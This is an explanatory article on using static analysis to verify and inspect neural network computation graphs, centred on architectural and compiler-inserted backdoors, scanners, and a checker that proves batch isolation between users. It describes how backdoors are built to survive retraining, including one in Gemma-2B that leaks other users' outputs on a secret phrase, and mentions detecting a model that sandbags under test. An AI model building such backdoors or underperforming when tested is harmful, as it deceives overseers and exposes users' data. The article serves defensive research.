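# Static analysis and rewriting of neural network computation graphs for safety

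## Neural networks as programs that can be analysed without running them

Static analysis derives facts about every possible run of a program without running it. Compilers have used it since the early 1960s to make programs faster, and *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) describes its later spread to bug finding and verification. A trained neural network is an unusual kind of program, made up of a list of mathematical operations and a very large collection of numbers set by training. Software can store the operations explicitly as a graph, so researchers can apply compiler methods to prove limits on what a network can output, look for deliberately hidden logic, and change or remove parts of the network. How well these methods work depends a good deal on whether what researchers want to analyse or change is in the operations or in the numbers.

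### One small network

The network below takes two numbers and returns one. It is written in the text form of ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for trained models. A complete file also has a header with version numbers.

```
G (float[N, 2] X) => (float[N, 1] Out)
<
  float[2, 2] W1 = { 1, 1, 1, 1 },
  float[2]    B1 = { 0, -1 },
  float[2, 1] W2 = { 1, -2 },
  float[1]    B2 = { 0 }
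>
{
  H   = Gemm(X, W1, B1)
  R   = Relu(H)
  Out = Gemm(R, W2, B2)
}
```

X is a table with N rows, one pair of inputs to a row. `Gemm` multiplies its first argument by a matrix and adds a row of constants, and `Relu` replaces every negative number with zero. For a pair (x₁, x₂), H therefore holds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the whole network computes

Out = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

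On zeros and ones this is exclusive-or: the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The three lines in braces are the computation graph. Each line is a node that applies an operator, and the arrays that pass between nodes (H and R) are the edges. An intermediate representation (IR) is a format in which a compiler or analyser reads and changes such a graph. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that current neural network verifiers use ONNX as their IR.

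The numbers between the angle brackets are the weights. People write the operators, and in a real network training sets the weights. Changing the −2 in W2 to −1, without changing any operator, turns exclusive-or into ordinary "or", which also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Large models often store the operators and weights in separate files. An ONNX file cannot exceed two gigabytes, but the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, take up at least 16. The graph therefore refers to them by file name and position, as *ONNX introduction* explains.

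The ONNX specification restricts graphs in ways that make them easier to analyse. A graph has no side effects or cycles, every value has one definition, and the nodes are ordered so that each uses only values that already exist. An analyser can therefore process each node once, whereas a program with loops would require it to repeat the analysis until its conclusions stopped changing. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Khatchadourian (2026) credits much the same properties with making whole-graph optimisation tractable. ONNX does have operators for branches and loops, which contain further graphs, but its introductory guide advises against using them where possible because they are slow and complex. Many models also begin as Python code, from which a graph must first be captured. PyTorch's compiler falls back to ordinary step-by-step execution wherever it meets Python that it cannot capture.

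A proof about a graph relies on the definitions of the graph's operators, and ONNX's definitions are weak. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described convolution, a standard image-processing operator, in a single sentence, with no mathematical definition. A working group formed in 2024 to write precise definitions for a safety-related subset of ONNX, and *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), on learned models in aircraft, leaves these definitions to the group. The group had announced no release date by 2026, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). That paper instead lists what any definition of a model format must supply, so that the language for writing properties to verify does not depend on ONNX's definitions being finished.

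### Testing, proof and two kinds of error

Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Suppose the small network's output must never exceed 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. It passes on all four combinations of zeros and ones. But about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between 0 and 1, which makes roughly 10¹⁸ pairs, and practical networks can have thousands of inputs. Testing is even more misleading when failures are rare. *AI Safety via Static Analysis* (gelisam, 2026) presents a demonstration network that errs on only a few inputs, which differ after each training run, so a small batch of tests would suggest that it never errs.

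Cordeiro and colleagues give the usual form of the problem. Let P be a condition on the inputs, Q a condition on the outputs, and f the function that the ONNX file defines. A verifier must decide whether

for every x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses an aircraft collision-avoidance controller that takes five measurements and outputs one of five advisories. One property in the benchmark is that the network does not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

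A static analysis can cover every permitted input to the small network in one pass by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. If x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 1], then H holds one value in [0, 2] and one in [−1, 1]. `Relu` turns these ranges into [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output is the first value minus twice the second, so it lies in [−2, 2]. This proves that the output never exceeds 3, but not that it never exceeds 1.5, which is also true because the actual maximum is 1. The calculated range is too wide because it includes the case where the first value is 2 and the second is 0, which no input can produce.

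An analysis is *sound* if it never declares a property to hold when it does not, so it misses no danger. It is *complete* if it confirms every property that does hold, so it raises no false alarms. The range calculation is sound but incomplete, since it raises a false alarm over 1.5. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone. Meyer observes in *Soundness and completeness* that a tool that rejects everything is sound and a tool that accepts everything is complete. For programs in general-purpose languages, Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out an analyser that always gives the right answer. The theorem does not apply to a network with a fixed graph, because one could in principle try every input, but an exact answer can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

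gelisam argues that false alarms are tolerable because they do less harm than missed dangers. If an analyser wrongly passes a dangerous model, the owner deploys it and the damage may be irreparable. If it wrongly rejects a safe one, the owner loses some time training another. This assumes that an acceptable model will turn up before long, and gelisam concedes that retraining until the verifier accepted the result did not work; the training procedure had to change. Ranges also became too wide to be useful on attention layers, the components with which language models relate one word to another. Meyer, who considers soundness essential, warns that programmers abandon a tool if its useful reports are hard to find among spurious ones. For ordinary software, soundness with few false alarms is possible in a narrow field. Cousot (2008) describes Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical embedded programs,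 as missing no runtime errors and raising few or no false alarms on programs of that kind, at a scale of millions of lines.

Which error is dangerous depends on what people do with the answer. Meyer's example is dead code, which no run can reach. A style checker that wrongly reports live code as dead wastes a minute of a programmer's time, but an optimising compiler that makes the same error deletes the code and breaks the program. Removing part of a neural network that was wrongly judged to be unused can likewise break the network.

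### What compilers do with programs

Dataflow analysis passes facts along from one statement to the next.

```
debug = 0
level = debug * n
if (level > 0) print(password)
```

The analyser starts with the fact that `debug` is 0. By its rule for multiplication, `level` is then 0 for any integer `n`, so the condition is never true and the compiler can remove the `print`. The analyser needs a rule like this for every kind of statement. Where two paths through a program join, it treats `level` as 0 only if it is 0 on both, so its conclusions hold for all paths. Clang's *Data flow analysis* gives this as the point of the technique. The facts can also be labels. An analyser that marks `password` and everything computed from it as secret can report each place where a secret might reach the screen.

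Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, so that the result covers every concrete run. The range calculation on the small network was an example that used intervals as the descriptions. The choice of description is called the *abstract domain*. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation*, compares the method to rounding up prices. Four items that cost $75.60 in total come to $90 if a shopper rounds each price up to the next ten dollars. A shopper with $90 can be sure of having enough, but one with $80 gets a false alarm, because $80 would cover the actual total.

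```
a = read()    // between 0 and 1000
b = read()    // between 10000 and 10050
c = a ^ b     // exclusive-or, bit by bit
```

Each operation needs a rule for computing ranges, and people make mistakes in these rules, so an analyser's code can be unsound even when its method is sound on paper. The compiler researcher Regehr uses this program in *Checking Up on Dataflow Analyses* and supposes that an analyser has put `c` between 9225 and 12255, but the inputs 830 and 10041 give 9223. Finding the tightest correct range, 9216 to 10239, took a brute-force search. Regehr recommends pairing every such analysis with a checker that runs programs and looks for values outside the predicted ranges.

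Rewriting changes the program. The documentation of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, lists analysis passes separately from transform passes, and *llvm instcombine* quotes a small example of a transformation from LLVM's own source:

```
y = x + 1
z = y + 1
// the second line becomes:  z = x + 2
```

A rewrite rule pairs a pattern with its replacement. According to Xie, Naik and colleagues in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, an optimising compiler is sound if it applies such rules only where the program's results stay the same. Replacing (x + 1) + 1 with x + 2, for example, is exact for integers but fails in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic at x = 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number twice leaves it unchanged and adding 2 does not. Compilers for neural networks apply similar rules to whole arrays. They compute constant parts in advance, drop operators whose outputs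 are unused, and fuse neighbouring operators into one, which Khatchadourian ranks as the most important optimisation. These are function-preserving rewrites, at least in exact arithmetic. A behaviour-changing edit is meant to alter some of the outputs, so it needs a justification other than unchanged results.

### What "unwanted computation" can mean

Sometimes the unwanted part of a network is an operator or a branch. Someone with access to the graph of the small network could add a node that compares X with a fixed pair of numbers, and another that replaces Out with a chosen value when X matches the pair. This would not change the existing weights, and retraining them would not remove the extra nodes. Such hidden trigger logic is called an architectural backdoor. Because it has a definite position in the graph, an analyser can locate it and a rewrite can delete it. Intent is harder to establish,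 because benign models also use comparisons and selections.

A flow of information can be unwanted even where every operator is ordinary. The N rows of X might come from N different customers whose requests a server processes together to save time. In the small network, each row of Out depends only on the same row of X, whatever the weights are, because `Gemm` and `Relu` treat rows separately. An operator that averaged or reordered rows would end this separation. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) presents a checker that uses dataflow analysis to follow each user's data through an ONNX graph. The checker is meant to prove non-interference, the property that one party's input cannot affect another party's output, and its evaluation used 1,680 model files. Here the search is for a path from one party's input to another's output,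 which may be long and contain no single suspicious step.

Training can also put an unwanted behaviour into the weights. In the small network, exclusive-or and ordinary "or" differ by one number, and inspecting the operators or the paths between them cannot distinguish the two, so the analysis has to include the numbers. gelisam's second demonstration does this for sandbagging, in which a model performs badly under test to seem harmless. The network adds numbers, and part of its input indicates whether it is under test or in use. The inputs can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each context and a column for each addition problem. A sandbagging network makes mistakes in the testing rows and none in at least one other row. gelisam therefore uses range analysis to look for a column in which every answer is wrong. If one exists, every row contains a mistake, and the network is not sandbagging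 in this sense.

The check is sound, but it also rejects networks that conceal nothing if their mistakes are scattered over several columns. It also depends on a toy task for which someone could define in advance both the right answers and what concealment would look like. Such a definition is seldom available for the broader behaviour of a large model. In those cases, researchers search the weights for *circuits*, parts of a network that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

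Removing an unwanted computation can also be difficult. Deleting a planted comparison and the selection that depends on it restores the original network. But suppose the owner of the small network wants it to stop answering 1 to (1, 0) while still answering 1 to (0, 1). Changing W2 or B2 cannot achieve this, because H has the same values for both pairs. The owner would have to change the first layer, which every other answer also depends on. For each kind of unwanted computation, the questions are whether it can be found and whether it can be removed without damaging the rest of the network.

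## Finding operators and branches that should not be in the graph

An architectural backdoor is a specific part of the graph, but an ONNX file does not record who added each node or why. An analyst with a trusted copy of the graph can compare the file against it. Without one, the analyst has to decide from the structure alone which parts an honest designer would not have included.

### A dormant branch in the small network

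The lines below are the body of the exclusive-or network with a side branch added. `Match` is shorthand for a few comparison operators.

```
{
  H   = Gemm(X, W1, B1)
  R   = Relu(H)
  Y   = Gemm(R, W2, B2)
  T   = Match(X, K)       // true where a row of X equals K
  Out = Where(T, C, Y)    // C where T is true, otherwise Y
}
```

The attacker chose the constants K and C. The network's output is unchanged for every row except K, so the branch is dormant.

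An analyst can find the additions immediately by comparing the graph with the original. Starting from X, the analyst gives each node a fingerprint calculated from its operator, its settings and the fingerprints of its inputs. The calculation ignores node names and uses only the shapes of trained weights, since retraining changes their values. H, R and Y then match the original, where Y is named Out. `Match`, `Where`, K and C have no counterpart there.

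An analyst without the original can search for signatures, which are descriptions of suspicious structure. This branch fits two common ones. It contains a gate, where one computed value determines which of two others goes forward, and it forms a bypass, a path from the input to the output that avoids every trained weight. Another signature is an operator outside the standard set. Searching for one would find `Match` if the attacker had supplied it as a custom operator, but not if it consists of ordinary comparisons.

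Reachability analysis finds the nodes that lie on some path from the input to the output, and compilers use it to discard the rest. It does not help here because both added nodes lie on such a path. The branch is dormant only because of the values that pass through it. Range analysis helps in one special case. If inputs always lie between 0 and 1 and K is (−5, −5), the analysis proves that T is never true, and a compiler may delete the branch. If K is a permitted input, T could be either true or false, and the branch stays.

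*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that ranges can also be used to find components whose outputs always lie between the same constants, whatever the weights are. T is one such component, since its output is always between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Softmax, the operator most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities, is another, so this check needs a list of exceptions.

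### Why retraining leaves the branch in place

Bober-Irizar and colleagues introduced architectural backdoors, and their experiments remain the clearest test of whether retraining removes them. They compared their design with two backdoors in the weights. An attacker creates the first, BadNets, by training a model on doctored images, and the second by editing the weights by hand. In each case the trigger was a small checkerboard patch in the corner of an image.

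All three backdoors worked when the user ran the attacker's model unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the patch cut the accuracy of the model with the architectural backdoor from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is chance. The BadNets model fell from 81.2% to 10.1%, and the handwritten one from 77.0% to 19.6%. When the user further trained a model for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the architectural backdoor kept working, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and the handwritten one disappeared after a single pass through the data.

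In the last experiment, the user discarded the attacker's weights and trained from scratch to recognise faces. Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained each kind of model 50 times. After retraining, the patch affected the two models that had carried weight backdoors no more than it affected a clean one. It still reduced the accuracy of the model with the altered architecture to chance, and in the paper's examples that model labelled every face with the patch as Will Smith. The altered architecture also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary faces.

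The operators that detect the trigger contain no weights, so training cannot change them. It can sometimes work around them, however. If the detector responds faintly to ordinary images too, the rest of the network may learn to subtract its effect, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen with some of their designs. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, avoided the problem with a detector d that ideally gives exactly 1 on the trigger and exactly 0 on everything else. If f is the honest network, the altered one can compute

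f*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x)).

On ordinary inputs this equals f(x), so training proceeds as if the branch were absent. On the trigger it equals zero whatever the weights are. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is then also zero, so even training examples that contained the trigger would not teach the network to respond to it differently.

Langford and colleagues built twelve types of architectural backdoor and trained a network with each on CIFAR-10. All twelve succeeded whenever the trigger was present, and none reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. With the same random seed, the trained weights were bit-for-bit identical to those of a clean network, so inspecting the weights alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

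*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), describes a more demanding experiment by Langford and colleagues, who reset the weights and retrained on clean data from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. According to the survey, their backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after retraining, while BadNets succeeded less than 2% of the time. Langford and colleagues' 2024 paper does not include this experiment or these figures, which may come from the version they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' face-recognition test supports the same conclusion and is safer to cite.

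### Reading code and comparing graphs

The survey also reports that only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed an added branch. The reviewers in the original study were eleven people from a university computer science department, five of them undergraduates. Langford and colleagues gave them two minutes with the Python code of each model and told them it might contain a backdoor. They found the backdoor in 37% of the 30 viewings of altered models. They also suspected harmless code in 63% of those viewings, and in 40% of the 25 viewings of clean models. Langford and colleagues call this anecdotal evidence, which seems right for a sample this small.

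The participants were reading source code, which can mislead in ways that a graph cannot. One backdoor in the study used letters from other alphabets that look like an x, so several variables appeared to be one. A graph shows these as separate edges regardless of their names. Langford and colleagues therefore advise checking the compiled graph. However, torchviz, a common tool for drawing graphs, shows only the components with trainable parameters, so it omits most architectural backdoors.

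The security company HiddenLayer published a diagram of an altered image classifier, with the original operators in green and the added branch in red. The colours make the branch easy to see, but HiddenLayer knew which nodes to colour because it had added the branch itself. Anyone else needs a reference graph they have reason to trust in order to identify the added nodes.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) proposes comparing the training graph with a trusted copy. The defense targets malicious code that changes how training calculates the network's error and so teaches the network a second, hidden task. This attack requires extra passes through the network, which add nodes to the training graph. An expert checks the correct graph once and signs it. Software then compares the graph in use with the signed one at every training step, because an attack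 can succeed even if it runs only at some steps. Counting the nodes that calculate errors would not be enough, since the attacker's code can do that calculation without calling the usual functions.

The scheme assumes that the attacker controls only the error calculation and cannot tamper with the signed graph. An architectural backdoor may violate the assumption about the graph. If the attacker published the architecture, the reference already contains the backdoor branch, and every later comparison will show a match.

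Independent references are often inexact. Langford and colleagues point out that the version of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, in PyTorch's model library differs from both the network in the original paper and a popular community version. Someone who compares a downloaded model with any of these should expect harmless differences and will have to judge each one. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an exact specification of the intended architecture from the start. This helps the developers and anyone they give it to, but not someone using a model from an unknown source.

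### Signatures and scanners

Scanners apply signatures to many models. Protect AI, another security company, runs a scanner called Guardian on Hugging Face, a public site where many developers download models. Childress and colleagues report that in six months Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and produced 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings across 51,700 models. They do not count architectural backdoors separately from other findings. Guardian flagged at least one file, SoccerTwos.onnx, as containing such a backdoor. The file shares its name with a simulated football game that people use to practise reinforcement learning.

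Childress and colleagues add that no public analysis had shown that any of the flagged branches could be triggered, so they treat the branches as suspicious, not as confirmed exploits. That caveat is hard to reconcile with another passage in the survey, which calls Protect AI's discoveries the first confirmed examples of branches inserted during compilation or export "in the wild". A signature match alone does not prove that a branch is a backdoor. Langford and colleagues found that part of YOLOv5, a popular network for locating objects in images, looks much like a backdoor.

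A scanner can also miss backdoors because the same logic can take many forms. Langford and colleagues searched at random for ways to build one basic logic gate from ordinary operators without weights. With four operators they found 1,067 exact versions and 7,709 nearly exact ones, and the number grew exponentially as they allowed more operators, so no list of forbidden gates could cover them all. Langford and colleagues suggest a broader rule that bans any run of several operators without trained weights, with exceptions for known harmless cases such as the Mish activation function.

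Examining where a backdoor can get its information is more promising. An attacker who does not know the final weights needs to read values whose meaning does not depend on those weights, such as the raw input. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that trigger detectors consistently failed when they read the image after it had passed through trained layers, because retraining changes what those layers' outputs represent. They concluded that a defender could reject every architecture with a direct connection from input to output.

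That rule is too narrow, because one of Langford and colleagues' backdoors reads only the network's own output scores. The third score, for example, still refers to the third class after retraining, so the attacker knows what it means without knowing any weights. They therefore also count the network's outputs, and embeddings from layers that training leaves fixed, as places to watch. A defender has to trace where data from each of these places goes, and label tracking is well suited to this. A typical network has only a few such places, so tracing them is much less work than judging every operator.

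*Static Vulnerability Analysis of Neural Network Computational Graphs* (Harishankar, 2026), a four-page paper, applies static analysis to a wider range of faults. Its tool, CGVulnScan, reads ONNX and TensorFlow graphs without running the model or using its training data. It checks for numerical errors, leakage of training data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs (inputs with small changes that cause wrong answers). It does not check for backdoors. Harishankar tested it on three image classifiers, taking about 2.6 seconds for each. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetV2-S, which were designed for efficiency, received up to 23 times as many adversarial warnings as ResNet-50 and up to 8.4 times as many privacy warnings.

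These are raw counts of warnings, and Harishankar qualifies the comparison. A network with more suspect operators will produce more warnings, whether or not anyone can exploit those operators. Measuring how often the warnings are right would require models with known faults and models known to lack them. The privacy warnings have a more basic problem. Two networks can have the same graph even if only one has memorised its training data, so a warning based on architectural patterns would be the same for both.

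### When the compiler adds the branch

A neural network program can be compromised even if its architecture and weights are clean. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler that inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles a clean copy of the compiler, it inserts the code that makes both insertions, so someone could read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong.

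In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that the same can happen to neural networks. They altered TVM, a widely used machine learning compiler, so that it adds a detector and a gate to its internal graph before translating the graph into machine code. The compiled networks gave the attacker's chosen output on every triggered input and their normal output on all others. Testing could hardly have exposed this, because the trigger for images was as hard to guess as a random string of 300 binary digits, and even a much simpler trigger for text did not occur once in Wikipedia.

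Clifford and colleagues used the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra to see what a careful user might find in a compiled copy of BERT, an early language model. The top level of the program was unchanged, but one function further down made three extra calls, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. A user could guess the purpose of the extra functions from their names, but an attacker who distributes the compiled file can remove names, and 114 functions in this file already had none. They judge detection at this stage intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the precise attack.

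The branch is much easier to recognise in a graph than in machine code, so an analyst can look for it by comparing the graphs before and after the compiler rewrites them. But an uncompromised compiler also changes the graph. In the small network, it might fuse the first `Gemm` and the `Relu` into one operator, and a literal comparison would then show two nodes missing and an unfamiliar one in their place. The analyst therefore has to check whether permitted rewrite rules account for each difference. To do this, the analyst can apply the compiler's published rules to the original graph with separate software and compare the results. No function-preserving rule turns the original three lines into a graph that returns C when X equals K, so the added branch would remain unexplained.

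This comparison catches only what entered between the two graphs. It misses a branch in the original architecture, which appears in both graphs, and any branch the compiler adds after the second graph. Langford and colleagues therefore advise checking after all optimisations, but TVM can compile a whole model straight to machine code, which leaves no final graph to check. A malicious compiler could also print a clean graph and compile a different one.

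Clifford and colleagues sketched a backdoor in which two parallel threads would write to the same output, and the trigger would determine which finished last. A comparison of graphs would miss it because an ordinary computation graph does not represent this kind of timing. The researchers could not get it to work because TVM at the time ran such parallel loops one after another.

Other common safeguards would also miss a dormant branch inserted by a compromised compiler. A cryptographic signature identifies who released a model, but not whether the compiler they used was compromised. Metamorphic testing compiles several variants of a model that should behave alike and compares their outputs, but every variant would contain the same dormant branch, so the outputs would still match. Clifford and colleagues also dismiss static analysis of the compiler's source, because the malicious code contains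 no memory errors or similar faults. Their objection applies to tools that look for such faults, but not to a tool that checks the compiler's output against a specification.

They propose relying on provenance, meaning evidence for each step that turned the architecture and weights into the final program. They argue that inspecting a compiled file can be reliable only if someone has proved that the compiler's optimisations are sound and that the file results from them. They add that even these proofs may not be enough, since a correct optimisation can remove a security protection that the programmer wrote into the source.

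### Logic spread over ordinary operators

The branch in the small network is easy to describe because the comparison and the selection are next to each other, but attackers can separate them. Langford and colleagues describe an "interleaved backdoor", which has several partial detectors at different depths. The signal passes through some of the network's normal layers and around others, changing form as it goes. Each part may be a maximum, multiplication or subtraction of a kind that is common in networks without backdoors. The interleaved backdoors in their experiments always succeeded, took only 15 to 22 lines of code and slowed the network by 6 to 8%.

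Signatures are weakest here because an analyst may find no recognisable gate, no unknown operator and no single path that avoids all the trained layers. Childress and colleagues write that comparing graphs often fails against such designs too. That cannot be true of an exact comparison with a trusted original, which lists every added node, however harmless it looks. The claim is more plausible when the reference is inexact, because the added nodes are then scattered among many benign differences and nothing marks them as belonging together.

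Automated architecture search produces irregular networks full of unexplained constants and connections, so unfamiliar structure is no longer a sign of tampering. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to make such a search discover backdoors by itself, but the effects were tiny and further training removed them within a few passes. An attacker could still add a branch by hand to a network designed by search, and reviewers would have trouble noticing it. Backdoors can also take forms outside the known designs. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* extends the attack to language models and inserts it in a way that fits none of Langford and colleagues' categories.

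Langford and colleagues tested a defence that does not depend on finding the branch. They placed one small trainable layer before the network and another after it, so that the trigger reached the detector in an altered form. This disrupted the backdoors and reduced accuracy only slightly, but the hidden logic remained in the network, and an input that the first layer turned into the right pattern could still activate it.

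No one knows how often graph inspection catches interleaved designs, because public benchmarks contain mostly backdoors in data and weights, as Childress and colleagues found. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) showed that a backdoor in the weights can be almost impossible to distinguish from honest training. An analyst inspecting the graph has an advantage over one searching the weights, because every part of an architectural backdoor is an explicit node in the file. But when each node is ordinary, the analyst has to work out what the nodes compute together.

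## Tracking where information can flow

An analyst can check some safety properties by following where each piece of data can go, without working out what a group of operators computes. The best-developed example is batching, in which a server runs requests from different users through the model together. The users' data shares the same arrays throughout, so a single operator can carry data from one user's request into another's.

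In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues showed how someone could do this deliberately. They altered Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, so that when the attacker's prompt began with a secret phrase, the model copied another user's output into the attacker's. This attack and a second one, which overwrites the other user's output, together added 19 operators to a graph of more than 4,000. Isolation can also fail by accident, as it does in some models that route requests through shared sub-networks of limited capacity.

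Their defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, does not look for suspicious operators. It tries to prove non-interference between the users in a batch.

### Isolation as a property of two runs

Let f(X) be the model's output for a batch X, and let Xᵢ and f(X)ᵢ be the parts that belong to user i. Non-interference means that for every user i, and every two batches X and X′ of the same shape,

if Xᵢ = X′ᵢ, then f(X)ᵢ = f(X′)ᵢ.

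User i gets the same output whatever the other users send. This condition rules out both theft and manipulation, because in either case a change to one user's input would change another user's output.

Comparing two runs of an ordinary program is difficult because they may take different branches. *Wanilla* (2025) is a non-interference analysis for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers can run. Its definition needs one kind of step for runs that move in lockstep and another for runs that separate at a branch and meet again later. In a graph without branches or loops, every run executes the same nodes in the same order, so an analyser can describe each edge once for both runs. Küchler and colleagues give this constrained control flow as the reason their method can prove isolation, whereas similar tools for ordinary compiled programs usually only detect potential leaks.

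### Labels and shadow arrays

For every array of data in the graph, the checker keeps a shadow array of the same shape. Each element of the shadow array records whose input might have influenced the corresponding number.

1. The checker assigns each user a number, which serves as a label, and fills the shadow of the input array with these labels. Weights and other constants get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
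2. It sets down the label that each part of the output ought to have, normally that of the user who will receive it.
3. It goes through the graph in order. At each operator, a rule computes the shadow of the output from the shadows of the inputs.
4. It compares the shadow of the final output with the expected labels. If any element carries another user's label, the checker reports a possible leak. Otherwise it certifies the graph as safe for batching.

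Most of the rules are much simpler than the operators. `Relu` treats each number separately, so its rule copies the labels unchanged. Addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds. Matrix multiplication, convolution and taking a maximum combine the labels of all the numbers that go into each result. `Reshape` only rearranges numbers, so the checker applies the same rearrangement to the shadow.

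`Gather` and `Scatter`, which read and write at positions given by an index, need more care. If the index is a constant, the checker can determine which elements move. If it depends on a user's data, a sound rule has to allow for every position the index could select. The backdoor in Gemma-2B relies on such an index, which is normally 0 and becomes 1 when the secret phrase appears. Testers would have to guess the phrase to see the effect, but the checker doesn't need the phrase because it allows for both values.

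The obvious way to record several influences is to store a set of labels and take the union whenever two numbers meet. This is expensive, since a batch of 256 users would need 256 bits for every element of every array. Küchler and colleagues store a triple (F, a, b) instead, where F is a set of flags, a is the smallest label and b the largest. The rule for combining two triples is

(F₁, a₁, b₁) ⋆ (F₂, a₂, b₂) = (F₁ ∪ F₂, min(a₁, a₂), max(b₁, b₂)).

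Combining any triple with the neutral label, (∅, +∞, −∞), leaves the triple unchanged. A flag marks numbers from a random-number operator. These numbers don't depend on any user, but the checker cannot treat them as known constants, so it has to assume they could take any value.

Keeping only the smallest and largest labels in a set discards information that the checker doesn't need. The sets {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, for example, both become (1, 3), but both mean that data from more than one user has mixed. The checker only has to determine whether the set has exactly one member, and which one. A set has exactly one member when its smallest and largest labels are equal. Combining labels can lower the first number or raise the second but never the reverse, so no later operator can make mixed data look as if it came from one user.

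### An example with two users

In the calculation below, each user has one row of A. The flags are empty, so the table leaves them out.

```
                            data            labels
A                           3      5        (1,1)  (1,1)
                            2      8        (2,2)  (2,2)

B = A + 1                   4      6        (1,1)  (1,1)
                            3      9        (2,2)  (2,2)

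M = largest number in A     8               (1,2)

C = A / M                   0.375  0.625    (1,2)  (1,2)
                            0.25   1        (1,2)  (1,2)
```

The addition keeps the labels separate because each result depends on one element of A and a constant. Adding a second array with the same owners in the same rows would also keep them separate. The maximum depends on all four numbers, so its label is (1,1) ⋆ (2,2) = (1,2), and the division then passes this label to every element of C. If C is the output, the checker rejects the graph.

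The rejection is right. If user 2 had sent 2 and 4, the maximum would have been 5, and user 1's row would have changed from 0.375 and 0.625 to 0.6 and 1.

The checker can also raise false alarms. Suppose the graph subtracted M from every element of A and then applied softmax to each row. Softmax gives the same probabilities when every score in a row falls by the same amount, so in exact arithmetic M would cancel out and neither user would affect the other, but the labels would still be (1,2). The analysis is therefore incomplete, though it is sound if each rule is correct.

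### What the checker found in public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. Of its 546 repositories, they took the 519 with permissive licences and kept the model versions that store numbers as 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers. That gave 1,680 files, about a terabyte of data. The checker proved 361 of them isolated and found leaks in 269. It traced the leaks to `DynamicQuantizeLinear`, a standard ONNX operator, rather than to a planted backdoor.

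The other 1,050 files, or 62.5%, received neither verdict. For the analysis to finish, a file had to be valid ONNX, and the size of every array had to be known once the researchers had fixed the adjustable dimensions. The researchers also had to establish whether the model used batching and which dimension separated the users, and the checker needed a rule for every operator in the graph. A model's failure to meet these requirements is not evidence that it leaks, so the study does not show how common leaks are in the whole collection. Some of the difficulty came from surveying other people's models in bulk, whereas an engineer who deploys a model should already know its dimensions and how it batches requests.

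Even the largest models took less than 30 minutes each to analyze on a server with 32 virtual processors and no GPU. This is a short delay, since the analysis happens only once, before deployment.

### How rounding to eight bits leaks data

Quantisation stores numbers in a shorter format to save memory and time. Dynamic quantisation chooses the scale for this while the model runs, from the numbers it is about to convert. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, give the usual formulas for 8-bit integers:

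α = (max(X) − min(X)) / 255

β = −round(min(X) / α)

X_q = clip(round(X / α + β), 0, 255)

Here α is the size of one step, β shifts the range so that it starts at zero, and `clip` keeps results between 0 and 255. The leak occurs when the maximum and minimum are computed over the whole batch, as M was in the example.

Suppose the smallest number in the batch is 0 and user 1 has the number 0.34. If the largest number in the batch is 2.55, the step size is 0.01, and 0.34 is stored exactly, as the integer 34. If user 2 sends an input that raises the largest number to 25.5, the step size becomes 0.1, and user 1's number is stored as the integer 3, which stands for 0.30. User 2 has changed a number in user 1's calculation, and user 1 may be able to detect the change in the output.

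Foerster and colleagues exploited this leak under favourable conditions, although Küchler and colleagues had thought that might be difficult. The attacker shared a batch of two with the victim, knew which model was running and could see the probability of the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). By trying candidate tokens and comparing their effects, the attacker recovered between 99.6% and 100% of the victim's tokens. A commercial service would be harder to attack because differences in hardware and software add noise to the outputs.

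The risky setting, a batch-wide scale, is common. Foerster and colleagues found that it was the default for dynamic quantisation in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, and for one 8-bit floating-point mode in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. It was optional in SGLang, a similar program.

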